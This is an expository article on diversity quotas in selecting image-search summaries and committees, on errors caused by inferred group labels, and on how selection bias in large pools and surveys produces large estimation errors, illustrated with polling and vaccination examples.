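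A user can get a much larger summary by setting quotas for each attribute separately. For the pool of 3,500, quotas of half women, half darker-skinned people and a quarter from each age category would allow 540 pictures instead of 96. But separate quotas don't guarantee that every combination of attributes appears. Twenty lighter-skinned women and 20 darker-skinned men would meet the quotas for gender and skin tone without including any darker-skinned women. Cai suggests treating a combination such as Black women as an additional group with its own limits. This ensures that the combination is represented, but adds another small group that can run out.

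### Quotas that clash

Separate quotas can also be impossible to meet together when each is easy to meet alone. Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, give the example of a department choosing a recruiting committee from ten people:

| Name | Sex | Research area | Seniority | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | F | A | Junior | Local |
| Bob | M | A | Junior | External |
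| Charlie | M | A | Senior | Local |
| Donna | F | B | Senior | External |
| Ernest | M | A | Senior | Local |
| George | M | A | Senior | External |
| Helena | F | B | Senior | External |
| John | M | B | Junior | External |
| Kevin | M | C | Junior | External |
| Laura | F | C | Junior | Local |

For a committee of four, the department's targets round to two women and two men, two people from area A and one each from B and C, one junior and three senior members, and one local and three external members. The pool has plenty of people to meet each count.

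However, no committee meets them all. The member from area C has to be Kevin or Laura, and both are junior, so the other three must be senior. The two members from area A must then be men, since the only senior candidates there are Charlie, Ernest and George. The senior from area B is a woman, so the committee needs one more woman, who has to be Laura. But Laura and at least one of the two men from area A are local, and the committee may have only one local member.

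The quotas for any three of the four attributes can be met together. For example, Laura, Donna, Charlie and George meet every quota except the one for affiliation. Checking the attributes one at a time, or even three at a time, would therefore miss the conflict among all four.

### Deciding whether quotas can be met

With ten people, a computer can try all 210 committees of four. Larger pools need a better method, and whether one exists depends on the number of attributes. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) studies quotas that set a lower and an upper limit for each category. For a single attribute, including hierarchies such as countries within continents, the time needed to decide whether a committee can meet the quotas grows only in proportion to the number of candidates and categories. Two attributes take longer but are still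 manageable, and with three the problem is NP-hard.

The proof for three attributes uses three-dimensional matching, a classic NP-hard problem. An example is choosing 30 people so that each of 30 regions, 30 professions and 30 ages appears exactly once. With only regions and professions, this would be an ordinary pairing problem, which computers can solve quickly.

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, proved a similar result for groups of any kind. The problem is NP-hard once an item can belong to three groups, even if every quota is only a minimum or only a maximum. Allowing small violations does not help in general, because it is still NP-hard to distinguish a pool that can meet every maximum from one that could not even if the user doubled every maximum.

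These results are less of an obstacle for most image pools, because the difficulty comes from having many groups rather than many pictures. As Cai notes, two candidates that belong to the same groups are interchangeable, so only the number chosen from each combination of groups matters. For the pool of 3,500 pictures, a program has to find 16 whole numbers, one for each combination. When there are few groups and the summary is small, Cai's method takes time proportional to the number of candidates. But if the number of groups grows even slowly with the pool, then under a standard conjecture no method can do much better than trying every possible summary.

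If every quota is a minimum, each group has enough members and the minimums add up to no more than *k*, a program can meet the quotas without any search by filling them one group at a time and choosing the remaining items freely. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi also show that a large random summary will probably meet quotas that allow some leeway around each group's share of the pool. This helps little when the pool is skewed, because the targets are deliberately set far from those shares.

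Theoretical papers often assume that their fairness limits can be met. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026), which studies how fairly rankings distribute attention, acknowledges that its limits cannot always be met and discusses conditions that users can check, but its theory assumes that a solution exists.

### Enough pictures but too little variety

A pool can have enough pictures of a group but too little variety among them. Suppose the feature vectors of 44 pictures of men are all combinations of the same 12 patterns. The vectors then span only 12 dimensions, so any 13 of them enclose zero volume. With a quota of 20 men, every permitted set has a geometric diversity of zero. The P-DPP's formula then divides zero by zero, so the sampler can't draw a set.

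The pool contains a set of 20 women and 20 men with positive volume only if the women's vectors span at least 20 dimensions, the men's span at least 20, and the whole pool spans at least 40. If the two groups' spans overlap too much, the pool can fall short of 40 even when each group spans 20.

Sample-and-Project can fail even when such a set exists. A footnote in the 2018 paper by Celis and colleagues gives a counterexample with 2*n* features. The first group has 2*n* pictures, whose feature vectors are all at right angles to one another. The second has *n* pictures, which are copies of the first *n*. The footnote does not specify quotas, so this example uses *n* = 20 and a quota of 20 pictures from each group. The only selection with positive volume is all 20 pictures from the second group and the 20 from the first group that have no copy.

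If the algorithm starts with the first group, it picks 20 of the 40 directions at random. It then succeeds only if it avoids all 20 directions that the second group needs, which has a chance of about one in 138 billion. It always succeeds if it starts with the second group. A user who knows which group has the least variety can therefore avoid this failure by filling that group's quota first.

The authors' own safeguard is the β-balance condition. Let σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … be the singular values of the matrix of all the vectors, which measure how strongly the pool varies along each of its main directions. Let σ<sub>i,1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>i,2</sub> ≥ … be the same for group *i* alone. The pool is β-balanced, for a number β of at least 1, if

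σ<sub>i,j</sub> ≥ σ<sub>j</sub> / β for every group *i* and every *j*.

Each group must therefore span as many dimensions as the whole pool. If every group does, and the pool spans at least *k* dimensions, the algorithm cannot get stuck, because after fewer than *k* draws every group still has a picture that adds a new direction. In the counterexample, the pool has 40 nonzero singular values and the second group has only 20, so no β is large enough.

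A skewed pool will rarely pass this test, because a group of 44 pictures can span at most 44 dimensions. In the 2018 image experiment, each picture had 128 features, and the 444 pictures together almost certainly spanned more than 44 dimensions. If so, the pool was not β-balanced for any β, and the paper's guarantee did not cover it. The census pool had 715 non-Caucasian records and 992 features, so it probably was not β-balanced either. The paper proves that many datasets are β-balanced, but the proof assigns items to groups at random with equal odds, which produces groups of similar size.

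The sampler can still choose diverse sets when the pool fails the test, as it did in both experiments. The condition requires each group to span as many dimensions as the whole pool, but a group only has to fill its own quota. For example, if a pool consists of two near-identical men and two near-identical women, and the men look nothing like the women, β has to be enormous even though it is easy to choose one man and one woman.

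Real photographs are seldom exact blends of one another, so the volume usually approaches zero without reaching it. Xu and colleagues avoid zeros by adding a small constant, called a ridge, to each item's dot product with itself. With a ridge of 0.01, two identical pictures of length 1 score 1.01² − 1² = 0.0201 instead of zero. The ridge lets the sampler fill its quota but doesn't make the pictures any less alike.

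Near-duplicates cause more trouble when they belong to several scarce groups. Xu and colleagues show that a greedy method, which always adds the item with the best immediate gain, can keep choosing them because each one raises the count for each of those groups. Swapping single items afterwards may not repair the selection, since removing any one duplicate lowers all those counts.

### The same few pictures again and again

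When a search engine draws many summaries from one pool, quotas make each picture from the scarce group appear far more often than each picture from the larger group. If the pool holds 400 pictures of women and 44 of men, and every summary has 20 places for each group, a given picture of a man appears in 45% of summaries on average and a given picture of a woman in 5%.

If every picture in a group has the same chance of being selected, two independently drawn summaries will share about nine of their 20 men and one of their 20 women. The P-DPP is more likely to select distinctive pictures, which can only increase the expected overlap. After ten summaries with equal chances, a viewer would have seen practically all 44 men and about 160 different women. Each summary is balanced, but anyone who looks at several will see the same few dozen men repeatedly.

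There seem to be no measurements of this reuse. Celis and colleagues used a new pool for each repetition of their skewed-pool test and did not report how often particular pictures were selected. Reuse would be easy to measure by fixing the pool and counting how often the sampler selects each picture. The count would also show whether the sampler relies on a few unusual pictures within the scarce group, which the 45% average does not show.

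### Responses to a shortage

If a user wants 40 pictures, half of them of men, but the pool has only 17 men and plenty of women, the user could accept a smaller summary of 17 men and 17 women. This meets the target exactly but gives up six places, and every summary shows the same 17 men. With ten of each, the selection of men can vary, but each man still appears in 59% of summaries.

Relaxing the quota keeps all 40 places, but the best available split is 17 men and 23 women, or 42.5% men, which falls short for the group the quota was meant to help. Aziz (2018) defends soft targets in *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, partly because there may be too few female applicants to meet a fixed target, and partly because real diversity guidelines are often rules of thumb. That is reasonable for a guideline, but applying a soft rule to a legal minimum would allow a breach.

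With several attributes, someone also has to decide which target to miss. For the department's committee of four, Lang and Skowron compare two measures of distance from the ideal shares. Minimising the sum of the deviations selects Charlie, Donna, George and Kevin, three men and one woman. Minimising the largest deviation selects Ann, Charlie, Donna and George, which includes two women but also a second local member and nobody from area C. The two committees score similarly on both measures (totals of 0.8 and 0.9, largest deviations of 0.25 and 0.20), so a choice of formula that looks technical decides whether women or area C are underrepresented.

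Repeating three of the men would fill all 20 places but add no new men to the page. A set with repeats also has zero volume under geometric diversity, so the user would have to add them after the draw. Repeats are hard to justify on a page of images and impossible on a committee, where nobody can hold two seats.

The program can also return no selection and report that the quotas cannot be met. In Cai's college example, the admissions officer lets the weight on grades vary between 0.45 and 0.55. The search may find weights that satisfy the quota for women but none that also satisfy the quota for Black students, in which case the algorithm reports failure. The officer then reconsiders the rule of roughly equal weights and finds that 0.6 for grades and 0.4 for SAT scores meets both quotas. Returning nothing is hardly acceptable for a search engine, which has a page to fill. A failure report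 is most useful when it includes the group that ran out and the number missing. From "three men short", for example, the user can work out how far to shrink the summary or how many more pictures to look for.

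## When group labels are missing or wrong

A sampler counts labels, so a picture of a man labeled "woman" fills one of the women's places. Most pictures on the web have no such label, so a search engine would have to add one with a classifier, a program that guesses a person's gender or skin tone from the picture. Even with an accurate classifier, much of the original skew returns.

### A 5% error rate in a skewed pool

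Suppose a pool has 100 pictures of a minority group and 900 of a majority group, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each. It labels 140 pictures "minority", 95 correctly and 45 wrongly, so only 68% of them show the minority. It labels the other 860 "majority", and only five of those are wrong. A summary that takes half its pictures from each label is therefore about 34% minority, even though its labels are split evenly.

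In general, let *s* be the minority's share of the pool, *a* the error rate for minority items and *b* the error rate for majority items. The minority's true share of the items labelled "minority" is

*P* = *s*(1 − *a*) / (*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*),

and its share of the items labelled "majority" is

*M* = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

If a quota gives a share *t* of the places to the label "minority", the summary's true minority share is *tP* + (1 − *t*)*M*. With 5% errors in both groups and *t* at one half, the shortfall grows quickly as the pool becomes more skewed:

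| Minority share of the pool | Correct among items labelled "minority" | True minority share of the "balanced" summary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% | 42% |
| 10% | 68% | 34% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 2% | 28% | 14% |

Mislabeled majority items cause nearly all of the shortfall in the summary's true minority share, because there are so many more majority items to mislabel. In the pool with 10% minority items, cutting the error rate for the majority from 5% to 1% raises that share from 34% to 46%, while the same cut for the minority leaves it at 34%. A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well quotas will work.

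A user who knows both error rates can compensate with a larger quota. In the 10% pool, a summary of 40 with 29 pictures labelled "minority" and 11 labelled "majority" has about 20 minority pictures on average, give or take two or three. In the 2% pool no quota is large enough, since even a summary containing only pictures labelled "minority" would be only 28% minority.

These figures assume that pictures are chosen at random within each label. A sampler that is more likely to pick some pictures than others may do worse. A P-DPP, for instance, tends to pick pictures that look unlike the others, and a mislabelled picture may well be one of them.

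### Probabilities in place of labels

Compensating with one error rate per group ignores that some guesses are much more reliable than others. Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use separate probabilities of group membership for each item. For example, a hiring site that knows only its candidates' surnames could get these probabilities from US census tables, which give the racial make-up of the people with each surname. The method assumes that the probabilities are correct and that the errors for different items are independent.

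Each item also has a score, and the aim is to find the selection with the highest total score that meets the quotas for the true groups. Nobody can check those quotas directly, so the method replaces each group's count with its expected count, which is the sum of the selected items' probabilities of belonging to that group. Two candidates with a 60% and a 30% chance of being Black add 0.9 to the expected count of Black candidates. Finding the best selection under these quotas is NP-hard even with two groups. The algorithm therefore first solves an easier problem that allows fractions of an item, then rounds every fraction up. With *p* groups, at most *p* items are fractional, so the selection is at most *p* items too large.

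The probabilities of group membership have to take scores into account. If reviewers unfairly give one group low scores, a high scorer with that group's label is unusually likely to be a mislabelled member of the other group. Because the algorithm selects high scorers, a single error rate for everyone with that label would understate how many of the people selected are mislabelled.

Mehrotra and Celis prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4*p* · e<sup>−δ²*k*/3</sup>, the total score is at least as high as that of the best selection under the true quotas, and no quota is missed by more than *p* + 2δ*k* items, where δ is a tolerance the user chooses. For two groups and 95% certainty, this limit is about 80 items in a summary of 100, which is too large to be useful, and about 780 in a summary of 10,000. But the bound is very loose. If the method's assumptions hold, the number of items from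 a group in a summary of 100 has a standard deviation of at most five.

Their first test shows that quotas on guessed labels can make a selection less balanced. They generated 500 candidates, 40% of them from a minority. About 64% of the candidates had around a 60% chance of being in the minority, and the rest had around a 5% chance. Giving each candidate the more likely label therefore labels 64% of the pool "minority". Selecting 50 candidates with each label then reduces the number labelled "minority", and the selection of 100 ends up about one-third minority, less than with no quota. For the expected number of minority candidates to reach 50, the selection must include about 82 candidates from the higher-probability set and 18 from the other. Quotas on probabilities brought the average gap between the two groups below 8 percentage points, compared with 19 points without quotas and more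 than 30 with quotas on labels.

In a test with surnames, Mehrotra and Celis selected 100 of 1,000 people and aimed for equal shares of four racial groups. The gap between the largest and smallest groups was 72 points without quotas, 21 with quotas based on each person's most likely label, and 11 with quotas based on the label probabilities. They had drawn each person's "true" race from the same census probabilities that the algorithm used, so the probabilities were correct by construction. Meeting the target also reduced the total score, which represented previous salary, by up to a third.

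The last, harder test used the image-search results that Celis and Keswani had collected, but only for the 41 occupations with the strongest gender stereotypes, while the classifier's probabilities had been adjusted to fit all 96. The aim was to select equal numbers of pictures that matched and broke the stereotype. The gap between the two fell from 52 points to 14, compared with 21 for the next best method. This was a large improvement with imperfect probabilities, but the summaries were still visibly unequal.

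Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, are more sceptical. They gave inferred race and gender to a fair-ranking algorithm that LinkedIn had deployed. When one program guessed the race of 3,251 chess players from their names, the adjusted ranking was less fair than the unadjusted one. The program labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. As a result, places meant for Hispanic men went to others, and Hispanic men were worse represented than before the adjustment.

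They also doubt that probabilities solve the problem. A method based on probabilities is fair on average over many lists, which may be good enough for a dating site, but an employer may draw up only one shortlist. The error rates can also be impossible to measure without the true labels. The first objection weakens as the summary grows, because random errors tend to cancel out, but the second applies to summaries of any size, because wrong probabilities produce the same bias every time.

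Later methods need less information about the errors. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (Duppala, Luque and colleagues, 2024) requires only a few numbers describing the noise and gives a worst-case guarantee, but for clustering rather than selection. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) concerns classifier training. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, only to estimate how often the group labels are wrong. This worked better than training on group labels predicted by CLIP, which gave no guarantee of fairness.

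*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) applies a graded approach to face datasets, in which each image has a score for how strongly it matches its ethnic label. The algorithm finds the ethnic group with the highest total score, removes the person with the lowest score in that group, and repeats. It tends to remove mislabelled people early because their scores are usually low. For the same reason, it also tends to remove correctly labelled people whose looks are less typical of the category, which could leave each group looking more uniform than it really is.

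### Selecting by resemblance to a control set

Celis and Keswani avoid labelling the pool. Their method searches it for pictures that resemble those in a control set, a small collection of pictures of visibly varied people. They tried sets of 12 pictures chosen by hand and sets of 24 drawn from portraits of parliamentarians, with equal numbers of women and men and of each skin tone. They use the same control set for every search.

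For a query *q*, each picture *I* in the pool gets a combined score for each control picture *F*:

(1 − α) · *A*(*q*, *I*) + α · *d*(*F*, *I*).

*A* measures the picture's distance from the query and *d* measures its distance from the control picture, so lower scores are better. The distances come from a neural network trained on general images. The weight α was one half in the main tests. At that weight, a picture at a distance of 0.2 from the query and 0.6 from the control picture scores 0.4. A less relevant picture, at 0.5 from the query but only 0.2 from the control picture, scores 0.35 and is selected first.

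The QS-balanced algorithm then fills the summary in rounds:

1. For each control picture, find the picture in the pool with the lowest combined score.
2. Add these pictures to the summary, skipping duplicates.
3. Repeat with the remaining pictures until the summary is full. If the last round yields too many, keep those with the lowest scores.

A slower variant, MMR-balanced, also penalises pictures that resemble ones already in the summary.

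Celis and Keswani tested both on their 2019 Google images and selected 50 pictures for each of the 96 occupations. They counted a picture as gender anti-stereotypical if it showed a woman in a job held mostly by men or a man in a job held mostly by women. They measured relevance as the average similarity to ten reference pictures of the job.

| Method | Anti-stereotypical | Dark-skinned | Relevance |
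|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results | 30% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Query score only | 35% | 13% | 0.47 |
| Equal numbers by inferred gender | 36% | 14% | 0.47 |
| QS-balanced | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |
| MMR-balanced | 45% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Control set only | 48% | 15% | 0.30 |

The classifier that inferred the labels had an error rate of 30%, and balancing by its labels added only one percentage point to what the query score achieved alone. The formula above predicts about the same gain. If 35% of a pool is anti-stereotypical and the classifier errs on 30% of each group, a summary with equal numbers of items from each inferred group is 37% anti-stereotypical.

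The rise to 45% is a smaller gain for women than it appears, because most of it came from adding men to female-dominated jobs such as nursing. Women made up 35% of the people in QS-balanced's summaries, compared with 45% in Google's results. Since 52 of the occupations employ mostly men and 44 mostly women, these averages imply that women's share rose only from about 27% to 32% in the male-dominated jobs and fell from about 66% to 39% in the female-dominated ones, where men now outnumbered them too. MMR-balanced did better, with implied shares for women of about 36% in the male-dominated jobs and 45% in the female-dominated ones.

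Skin tone barely changed on average, although it varied less from one occupation to another. Celis and Keswani attribute this to the pool of pictures. For the 35 occupations with no dark-skinned person of the less common gender, the algorithm had to use pictures from other occupations, which also made the results less relevant. Adding dark-skinned women to the control set raised their share of the summaries only to roughly their share of the dataset.

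But the scarcity of pictures of dark-skinned people cannot be the whole explanation. The algorithm could choose from all 9,600 pictures, 992 of which showed dark-skinned people. When it ignored the occupation and used only the control set, dark-skinned people still made up 15% of the selection, although the control set had equal numbers of each skin tone. The similarity measure probably reflected features other than skin tone, such as pose or background, so a better measure might help even without new pictures.

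The drop in relevance from 0.48 to 0.38 is hard to interpret because the main text and an appendix describe the reference pictures differently. The main text describes them as separate and hand-checked, but the appendix describes them as Google's own top ten for each job, which would favour Google's results.

### The "perfect" balance on celebrity photos

A second test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for gender and for facial features such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". The pool had 19,962 pictures, and the features served as queries. QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share from 8% to 23%, while the share of pictures that had the requested feature fell from 93% to 88%. For "smiling", the 50 pictures with the best query scores all showed women, whereas about a third of the pictures QS-balanced selected showed men. It changed nothing for "mustache", because every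 matching picture showed a man.

Here the method based on inferred gender seemed to do much better. Celis and Keswani report a share of exactly 50% for every query, at a relevance of 80%. Their appendix states that they scored this method with the true gender labels, but the classifier was only 95% accurate. With that error rate, a summary of 50 items would be exactly even only about a quarter of the time, and dozens in a row would almost never be. The 50% was most likely calculated from the inferred labels, in which case it was guaranteed in advance and the true balance is unknown.

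The true balance could be far from even for some queries. In a search for "bald", where all the matching pictures show men, the method looks for the best matches labelled "female". Those are likely to be bald men whom the classifier mislabelled.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) also balances search results against a curated reference set, across many combinations of attributes at once. Its algorithm removed nearly all the imbalance on one face dataset, but gaps remained on CelebA and the occupation images. The paper suggests estimated group labels may be the cause.

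### Attributes with no labels at all

If the attribute that matters has no label, quotas on another attribute evidently cannot stand in for it just because the two are correlated. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tests this with concern about climate change, which is related to party preference. It measures how far a panel's mix of views is from the pool's by the share of seats that would have to be reassigned for the two to match. The average was 9.4% for a uniform random draw and 9.5% with demographic quotas. Adding party quotas lowered it only to 9.1%, whereas quotas on climate concern itself lowered it to 3.5%.

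Random selection offers some protection when group labels are missing. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) drops one quota at a time and checks how often panels meet it anyway. Algorithms that draw from a small set of possible panels did worse than one that spreads probability across panels as widely as the quotas allow, because a small set may contain no panel with the right share of some unlisted group. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) finds that adding random noise to a ranking can improve its balance on an attribute the algorithm does not use. At best, though, random selection reproduces the pool's proportions, including any skew.

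### Objections to inferring labels

Some critics would object to predicting gender even if the classifier made no mistakes, and Dong and Wang (2026) set out their case in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. A wrong guess misgenders someone, which especially harms transgender people. A right guess still treats gender as something a program can read from a face or a name, which denies people the authority to define it for themselves. Categories limited to "woman" and "man" also leave out nonbinary people, so a quota of 20 women and 20 men excludes them however accurate the labels are.

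Dong and Wang accept these arguments but also defend some uses of inferred gender. A guess can contribute to an accurate statistic even if it has no authority over the person. Much discrimination depends on how others perceive someone. A recruiter who reads only a résumé reacts to the gender the name suggests, so guesses about perceived gender can help measure that bias. Banning all such guesses would leave some discrimination undetected. In 2013, for example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used inferred race to find disparities in car loans. Dong and Wang would allow inference only if it helps against discrimination in a way no other reasonable method can and its harm is kept as small as possible.

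Their defence applies more clearly to auditing a summary than to building one. An audit combines many guesses into one figure, whereas a sampler uses each guess to decide whether to include a particular picture or person. The difference matters less for image search, because viewers respond to the gender they perceive. For this reason, Celis and Keswani aim for "visible diversity" and set aside the true identities of the people pictured. "Most viewers would see a woman" is also a narrower claim than "woman". For a job shortlist or a citizens' assembly, a guess would affect a person's chances of being chosen, and the organiser can ask people how they identify.

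The usual reply to the critics is that nobody can check balance without labels. Celis and Keswani's work supports this. Their algorithm needs no labels for the pool, but they used labels to assemble some of the control sets and to score the results. Without them, nobody could have noticed that women's share had fallen. But this justifies only labels that are accurate enough for the purpose. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a study of insurance prices, shows that inferred race can make a disparity look smaller or larger than self-reported race does. It points to trusted third parties that could hold the real data and run the checks without revealing anyone's race to the insurer. For pictures, skin tone may be a better label than race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that racial categories change with time and place, and that people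 within one category can look very different.

Checking a summary takes far fewer labels than labelling a pool. Human raters can estimate a group's share of a search engine's results to within about five percentage points by labelling 400 randomly chosen pictures. People can also correct a classifier's guesses before a summary goes out. In the pool with 10% minority pictures, a rater would have to check about 40 of the classifier's guesses to find 20 pictures of each group, compared with about 200 pictures without the classifier. But the crowd workers who labelled the occupation images agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rater also never sees the minority pictures that the classifier misses, which may differ from the ones it finds, since gender classifiers have been less accurate for Black women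 than for other people.

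## When the members of a group in the pool are not typical of it

A quota sets how many women a summary contains, but it cannot change which women are in the pool. Suppose 40% of women chief executives run large companies, and the press publishes their portraits three times as often as those of women who run small ones. For every 100 women, the 40 at large companies supply 120 portraits and the other 60 supply 60, so 67% of the women's portraits in the pool show women who run large companies. If a sampler picks 20 of these portraits at random, about 13 will show women who run large companies, compared with eight in a sample that matches their actual 40% share.

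In general, when a sampler fills its quotas by drawing at random within each group, the items in the summary follow the distribution

*P*<sub>summary</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>g</sub> *t*<sub>g</sub> · *P*<sub>pool</sub>(*x* | *g*).

Here *x* is an item's features, *t*<sub>g</sub> is the target share of group *g*, and *P*<sub>pool</sub>(*x* | *g*) is how common those features are among the group's members in the pool. Quotas set *t*<sub>g</sub> but do not change *P*<sub>pool</sub>(*x* | *g*). Even with the right shares, the summary matches the population only if *P*<sub>pool</sub>(*x* | *g*) equals its population counterpart, *P*<sub>pop</sub>(*x* | *g*), for every group, or if errors in different groups happen to cancel out.

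A sampler that selects for diversity may pick more women from small companies if their portraits look unusual, but it would match the true mix only by chance.

Correcting the groups' shares can even make other averages less accurate. Suppose 40% of male chief executives run large companies, and the press publishes men's portraits at the same rate whatever the size of their company. In a pool with 10% women, 43% of the portraits show heads of large companies, which is close to the truth. A summary with the correct 27% women raises that figure to 47%, because it gives more places to women, whose portraits in the pool are less typical of their group than the men's are.

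### How a small correlation becomes a large error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error of an average taken from a pool. For each person *j* in a population of *N* people, *G*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the person has the trait of interest and 0 if not, and *R*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the person is in the pool and 0 if not. The pool has *n* people, a fraction *f* = *n*/*N* of the population.

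The pool's average is the population average of *R*<sub>j</sub>*G*<sub>j</sub>, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* gives

error = (average of *RG* − *f* × average of *G*) / *f* = Cov(*R*, *G*) / *f*.

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). If ρ is the correlation between *R* and *G*, and σ is the standard deviation of *G*, then

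error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

The formula works regardless of how people entered the pool, as long as the recorded values are correct. It also works when *G* is a number such as age or income.

For a pool of 250,000 people from a population of 250 million in which half have the trait, *f* is 0.001, the square root is about 31.6, and σ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.005 then gives an error of 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or 7.9 percentage points. A slight difference in behaviour is enough to produce that correlation. It arises when about 116 of every 100,000 people with the trait enter the pool, compared with 84 of every 100,000 without it.

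The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise estimate. A random sample of size *m* has an expected squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting that equal to the square of the error above gives

*m* = *f* / ((1 − *f*)ρ²),

which is about 40 in this case. The usual margin of error for 250,000 responses is 0.2 points, so an analyst who relied on it would be confidently wrong.

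Suppose a sampler draws a summary of 40 people at random from that pool. The draw adds random error about as large as the pool's error, so the summary is about as accurate as a random sample of 20 people from the population. A summary of 1,000 would be about as accurate as a random sample of 38. A larger summary reduces only the error from the draw, so no summary drawn this way can be more accurate than the pool.

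Pre-election polls show that correlations this small matter in practice. Meng imagines combining all the polls before the 2016 US presidential election into a dataset of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters. If 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters had responded, the 2.3 million responses would estimate his support about as accurately as 400 random ones. If the correlation were 0.05, even data on half the electorate, some 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random responses.

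Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares records for 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large for the records as for the survey.

The formula applies to each group separately, with the group's own ρ<sub>g</sub>, *f*<sub>g</sub> and σ<sub>g</sub>. If the targets equal the population shares and the sampler draws at random within groups, the summary's expected error is

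Σ<sub>g</sub> *t*<sub>g</sub> × ρ<sub>g</sub> × √((1 − *f*<sub>g</sub>)/*f*<sub>g</sub>) × σ<sub>g</sub>.

Quotas remove the error that comes from wrong group shares, but this sum remains. For the same correlation, the error within a group is larger when the pool contains a smaller fraction of that group. If ρ<sub>g</sub> is 0.01 and σ<sub>g</sub> is 0.5, the error is 5 percentage points when the pool contains 1% of the group and 9 points when it contains 0.3%.

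Collecting more data in the same way may not help, because the correlation can rise with the size of the pool. In the opening example, the correlation between running a large company and being in the pool is about 0.055 if the portraits cover 1% of women chief executives, and about 0.18 if they cover 10%. The error is 27 points in both cases because the press still favours large companies by three to one.

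Nobody can calculate the correlation from the pool alone, because *R* equals 1 for everyone in it. An analyst also needs the true population average for the same question, or at least for a similar one. Elections and vaccination records are among the few cases where that average is available.

### Quota polls, old and new

In the 1948 US presidential election, the main polls predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. Gallup's final forecast gave Dewey about 50% of the vote and Truman 44%, but Truman won by about 50% to 45%. The interviewers had quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and economic status, but otherwise chose whom to question. They tended to pick people who were easy to reach, and those people leaned more Republican than others in the same quota categories. The pollsters also stopped interviewing too early to catch a late swing to Truman.

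Statisticians already knew of this weakness. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) notes that Neyman's original argument for random sampling showed the limits of making a sample representative on chosen variables and hoping it would also be representative on the others.

In sample matching, a modern relative of the quota poll, a polling firm picks volunteers who resemble the members of a representative target sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines such a poll from the 2024 US presidential election, state by state. The correlation between responding and supporting Trump centred on −0.0044 for all respondents, and on −0.0030 after a correction for turnout. Meng had found about −0.005 in a similar poll for 2016, so matching left much the same gap in Trump's support as eight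 years earlier. For Kamala Harris, the correlation was near zero before the correction and 0.0013 after it.

### Vaccination surveys with the right demographics

In 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley and colleagues compared the answers with dose counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). All three surveys used weights, which give people from underrepresented groups more influence on the result, much as a quota gives them more places.

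| Survey | Typical size | Main weighting variables | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, city or rural area | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size | 14 points |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 per week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |

The Facebook survey's group shares partly explain its error. The survey did not weight on education or race, and its weighted sample had nearly 20 percentage points too few adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten.

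The Census survey is a better test of how much correcting the shares helps. Only 14% of its respondents in late March had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. Weighting raised their share to 39% and also brought the racial groups close to their true shares. The survey still overestimated the vaccination rate by more than ten percentage points in late May. The most likely reason is that respondents were more often vaccinated than other people of the same age, sex, race and education.

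Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence played a part. Both are related to vaccination, and neither large survey weighted on party or on rural areas within states. The Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about political preference, so it could not have weighted on party. It also invited only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address.

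Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Axios-Ipsos uses a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and the panel's operator supplies tablets and internet access to members who have none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Because the two surveys were then weighted similarly, most of the difference must come from who answered or how they answered.

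Part of the error may come from false or mistaken answers. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that the correlation is a poor measure of sampling bias in surveys because it leaves out other sources of error. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure reflects every difference between the survey and the benchmark, including question wording. They also tested whether errors of 5% or 10% in the CDC's count would change their conclusions. The large surveys were far off the benchmark however the error is interpreted, but the data cannot show exactly how much of the gap came from the choice of respondents.

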